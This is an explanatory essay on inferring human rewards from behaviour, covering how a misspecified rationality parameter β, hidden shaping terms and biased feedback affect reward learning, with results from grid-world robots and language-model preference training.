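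If the observer also considers a bonus for arriving at the open café, a bonus of 890 and a coffee worth −994.94 fit the same behaviour perfectly. Compared with the earlier answer, this adds 890 on arrival and subtracts 1,000 one step later, which cancels out at γ = 0.89. At her real discount factor of 0.9, it is a net loss of 10 whenever the café is open. The value of turning left therefore drops from about 3 to about −5, and going home becomes her best choice under the inferred reward.

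If the reward has one unknown, a single value fits best, and the constant c in Hong and colleagues' bound is above zero. If it has two unknowns, the bonus and the value of the coffee, the observer can raise the first and lower the second without changing the fit. In that case c is zero, and their result puts no bound on the error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate consider every combination that fits equally well and use the worst one.

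The disagreement about small changes in behaviour also comes from how error is measured. An observer who infers a preference of −0.01 instead of 0.01 makes a squared error of 0.0004 but the largest possible STARC error. If the scale of the reward is known, squared error is the more sensible measure, since the mistake lowers the woman's reward by just 0.01 per evening. But the scale is often unknown. A preference of 0.01 with β = 1 produces the same behaviour as a preference of 10 with β = 0.001, and reversing a preference of 10 is a serious mistake. STARC ignores scale, so reversing either preference gives the largest possible error.

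### Can we rule out the hidden terms?

For every true reward, however ordinary, there is a misleading one that fits the same behaviour. Knowing that the true reward is probably ordinary therefore does not, by itself, prevent an algorithm from inferring a loan of 990. Skalse and Abate discuss this point in the appendices to their long 2024 paper, as one of two versions of the objection that no sensible algorithm would make that inference.

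Always choosing the simplest reward that fits does not solve the problem. The algorithm would infer the same reward for a person whose true reward contains a hidden loan and for one whose true reward does not, so it would be wrong about one of them. To avoid this, we have to restrict both the true reward and the inferred one to a set that contains no misleading pairs.

Such sets exist, but the examples are limited. If only one transition in the environment carries any reward, potential shaping cannot turn one such reward function into another, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. Skalse and Abate point out that this is because the discount factor then does not affect which policies are best.

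A more common restriction lets the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. That excludes the gamble on the locked door. Potential shaping is still possible, but it uses the expected potential of the next state instead of the actual one. The observer calculates that expectation from the assumed dynamics, so wrong dynamics can still reintroduce a hidden term. Skalse and Abate also warn that a model may remain fragile on a restricted set of rewards even where their general theorems no longer apply.

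They also outline a probabilistic version. Suppose there is a 95% probability that the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards, such as simple ones, and the algorithm picks a reward from that set whenever one fits. If the human model tolerates the error for every reward in the set, the inference succeeds at least 95% of the time. Showing this tolerance is difficult, and they do not show it for any realistic set of human wants.

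The restriction is easiest to justify when an engineer describes the reward with a few known features, because the engineer can then check whether any combination of them adds up to a shaping term. It is harder to defend for human wants in general, because people ordinarily care about both an unpleasant task now and its later benefit. For example, someone who dislikes studying for an exam but values the result may behave much like someone who cares little about either.

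These theorems all assume a discount factor that is the same at every step. Skalse and Abate leave hyperbolic discounting and risk aversion to further work. The theorem does not carry over directly to a hyperbolic discounter, because a loan that has no net value to such a person today may look attractive or unattractive when it is a week away. This could make hidden terms easier to detect, but it also makes the target of inference less clear, since the person's ranking of plans changes as the time to act approaches.

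## What happens when people are assumed to be more rational than they are?

Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who is wrong only about β, the person's level of rationality, still recovers the full policy ordering. But Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β can badly damage reward inference. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes unlimited data from one source and a reward that can take any scale.

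### Three robots in a grid world

Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their tests in a 10×10 grid where every tile has one of four colours and each colour carries a reward. A robot is given the grid but not the rewards, which it learns from one of three kinds of human feedback. In a *demonstration*, the person steers through the grid. In a *comparison*, they pick the better of two routes. In an *emergency stop*, they see the robot's planned route and choose the step at which to halt the robot. The Boltzmann-rational model covers all three because each is a choice from a set of options.

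After five pieces of feedback, the robot averages the candidate rewards, weighted by probability, and acts on the result. Its regret is 0 if it earns as much true reward as possible and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

One robot assumed that β was 1. A second used a β fitted in advance to 20 pieces of feedback on four tasks with a known reward. A third knew the person's exact β. When the simulated people were very noisy, the first robot had much higher regret than the other two, which performed about equally well. Assuming a β of 1 did much less harm when people were more reliable than that.

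### Why too high is worse than too low

Three propositions in the paper help to explain the asymmetry. The first is that, when the chooser is perfect, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the observer assumes. This is wrong as stated, because for any positive β, a gap larger than the true one always fits a perfect record better, as in the street-corner example. The proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. But a weaker claim does hold for a choice between two options: every choice a perfect chooser makes is evidence for the correct ranking, and a low β only makes that evidence count for less.

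The second proposition is that the robot grows more confident as its assumed β rises. At β = 0, the robot learns nothing from feedback and keeps its prior. As β goes to infinity, it rules out every reward under which another option would have been better than the person's choice.

When a person mistakenly chooses an option worth Δ less than the best one, the robot's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × Δ) under the true reward. Here β is how rational the robot assumes the person is. If Δ = 1, this limit is 0.37 for β = 1 but only 0.00005 for β = 10. At the higher value, a single mistake can lead the robot to practically rule out the true reward.

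Suppose one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, and the person's true β is 0.1. They choose the better option only 52.5% of the time, and in about 16% of sets of five choices they pick the worse one at least four times. Two observers know the size of the gap but not which option is better, and start with even odds. After four wrong choices and one right one, each observer's odds in favour of the worse option are exp(3β), where β is the value that observer assumes. The observer who assumes β = 1 puts the odds at 20 to 1 and is 95% sure of the wrong answer, while the one who assumes β = 0.1 is 57% sure of it.

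Both observers now favour the same wrong option and would make the same mistake if they had to act immediately, but only the second has good reason to ask again.

### Why the theorem gives no protection here

With enough choices, the overconfident observer would also find the right answer, but it takes about 1,600 choices before the better option has a 98% chance of being ahead in the count. Hong and colleagues' algorithm had 10,000 observations, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' robots had five. With so little data, the assumed β determines how much the observer trusts a lucky or unlucky run.

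β also sets the relative weight of different sources. Say the five choices above were demonstrations with an awkward controller, and the person then answers one comparison carefully, with a β of 2, and picks the better option. Correctly weighted, the evidence gives the better option a probability of 85%. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both sources is 88% sure of the worse one.

Unlimited data do not always fix this. Suppose demonstrations with β = 0.1 show how someone chooses between a café and home, and comparisons with β = 1 show how they choose between a bakery and home. If the café is worth 10 more than home and the bakery is worth 2 more, an observer who assumes β = 1 for both sources infers differences of 1 and 2, and wrongly ranks the bakery above the café. The theorem does not cover this case because no single β describes both sources.

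The grid worlds also restrict the scale of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues treat the four colour rewards as a vector of length 1, so a robot that assumes too high a β cannot explain noisy behaviour by shrinking the reward and may have to change the reward's direction instead. In a simpler case with two colours, a red tile is worth 1 to the person and a blue tile 0, and the observer sees only choices between red and blank tiles. With a true β of 0.1, the person picks red 52.5% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that red is worth 0.1, and the fixed length then forces the value of blue to be 0.995 or −0.995, even though the observer has seen no choices involving blue. Villin and colleagues only cap the length of the reward, so the inferred reward can shrink but cannot grow past the cap.

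### When people are biased as well as noisy

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated short-sighted people, people who judged a route by its best moment instead of its total reward (an *extremal* bias), and people who overestimated the probability of good outcomes (optimists).

Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases, though often not to the level of a robot that knew the exact bias. For people who were both short-sighted and extremal, regret averaged 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. Fitting made little difference for optimists. The best β for an optimist varied with the reward, so a value from the calibration tasks did not carry over. Under strong optimism, no combination of reward and β came close to the person's behaviour.

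When people had a discount factor of only 0.1, the Boltzmann-rational model could match their behaviour well, but it did so about equally well with every candidate reward, so a close fit did little to show which reward was correct.

Some of the benefit of fitting β probably comes from greater caution rather than a more accurate model of the person. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the fixed β from 1 to 0.5, the performance of the robot watching short-sighted people came closer to that of the robot with a fitted β. Raising the fixed β to 5 made the robot perform worse.

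In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had earlier compared a longer list of biases, including loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting. They created 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and scored an observer by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Before seeing any behaviour, an observer that considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of 4.16. When the observer treated biased people as merely noisy, its loss could rise above this starting value, so it would have done better not to learn from them.

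In one grid-world example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a second one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer assumes that the person saw both rewards, and concludes that the nearby one can't be worth much less than the other.

The test was hard on the noisy model because log loss heavily penalises confident errors, including those that would not change what a robot does. The observer also assumed a β of 10 without fitting it, and Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a lower value would have reduced the loss.

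In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength did much better than one who treated the person's mistakes as random noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as assuming steep discounting in someone who actually plans only a few steps ahead.

A bias that the observer models correctly can also make a person's reward easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically whichever reward they had. The observer's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 expected from guessing. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690, because only those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake.

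### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can choose its questions also needs β to decide which are worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues' robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence between its beliefs after and before the answer.

Demonstrations were the most informative only when the person was fairly rational. This was unexpected, since a demonstration is a choice among all possible routes and so should reveal the most. A very noisy person's demonstrations often reveal little, whereas a comparison can limit them to two options that separate the likely rewards. Starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons, as is common, may therefore be the wrong way to learn from such a person.

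Underestimating β can do harm here. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. It undervalued comparisons and asked for too few of them, so correcting β mainly improved its choice of questions. In another simulation, the robot assumed 10 for every feedback type when the true values were between 0.1 and 1. Correcting β in that case mainly helped the robot interpret the answers.

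Seven people, aged 21 to 58, took part in a user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the marker keep sliding if a participant pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. To test each reward, the researchers fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four.

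Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a robot that chose its own questions (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The study confirms that the effect can occur with real people, but its 35 trials came from only seven participants. Trials by the same person are not independent, so the p-values may be too low. The difference between the two types of feedback might also be smaller with less awkward controls.

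Combining more types of feedback does not always help. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six types in ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). In the two movement tasks they highlight, noise harmed rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from descriptions, which score whole groups of similar situations. Averaging all six learned rewards worked as well as the best single type in one task, but no better than a typical single type in another.

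Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the feedback types whose reward models had lower uncertainty. These weights can't replace an estimate of β, because a model can have low uncertainty even when the feedback is consistently wrong. They also found that the correlation between a learned reward and the true one poorly predicted how well an agent trained on the learned reward performed.

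### Where could β come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why β and the reward cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. At least three strange pairs fit any behaviour perfectly. The person may want nothing and simply act this way, may want exactly what they do at each moment and always succeed, or may want the opposite and always fail. Observing the person in more environments does not rule out these possibilities.

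Preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude the strange pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies a person's reward and planner also determines their policy, and a few extra lines turn that policy into one of the strange pairs, so these pairs are close to the simplest possible. A realistic pair probably needs a much longer program, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, but they prove that reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost no length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

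To learn more, the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that do not follow from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β is one, since it excludes a person who always fails. Even with this model, the observer cannot separate β from the scale of the reward.

Calibration on known rewards relies on a different assumption, that people pursue the reward they see on the screen. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires getting people to adopt a given reward, which may be difficult outside the laboratory. A bored participant would look less rational than they are. The estimate must also hold for the real task, where the person may take more care. In addition, β measures reliability per unit of reward, and nobody knows how many points in a game equal one unit of what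 a person wants. Calibration is more dependable when it compares two types of feedback on the same task, because then only their relative reliability matters.

Some newer methods estimate reliability along with the reward. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let β depend on facts about the person comparing two answers, such as their age, and allow it to be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer. They can separate β from the reward only because they fix one part of the formula for β in advance. If they reversed the sign of that part, the same data would support the opposite reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

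*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each reward feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature. In a single batch of demonstrations, someone who overlooks a feature looks the same as someone who doesn't care about it. The method therefore collects a second batch after drawing the person's attention to the neglected features, and fits one reward to both batches with separate values of β.

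### A different β for every comparison

Horter and colleagues apply a varying β to the training of language models. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then receives

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. Preferences that look sound get a β near 1, and those that look biased get one near 0.

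Their main test used CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on these preferences. Before training, the model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while the varying β raised it to 67.6%. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1.

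Every fixed value of β failed, as the theorem about β would suggest. If three out of four preferences favour the biased answer, changing a common β changes the size of that answer's lead but not which answer leads. With separate values, the correct answer leads if the β for the preference favouring it is more than three times the β for the biased preferences.

The improvement therefore depends on how well the judge can tell the two answers apart. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used some questions with known answers to correct the judge and to choose t and k.

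The judge can be checked on these questions because they have correct answers, but many of the preferences that developers collect, such as those about tone or values, have none. Giving such a preference a low β may remove a bias, or it may override what the person really wants, a risk of paternalism that Horter and colleagues acknowledge.
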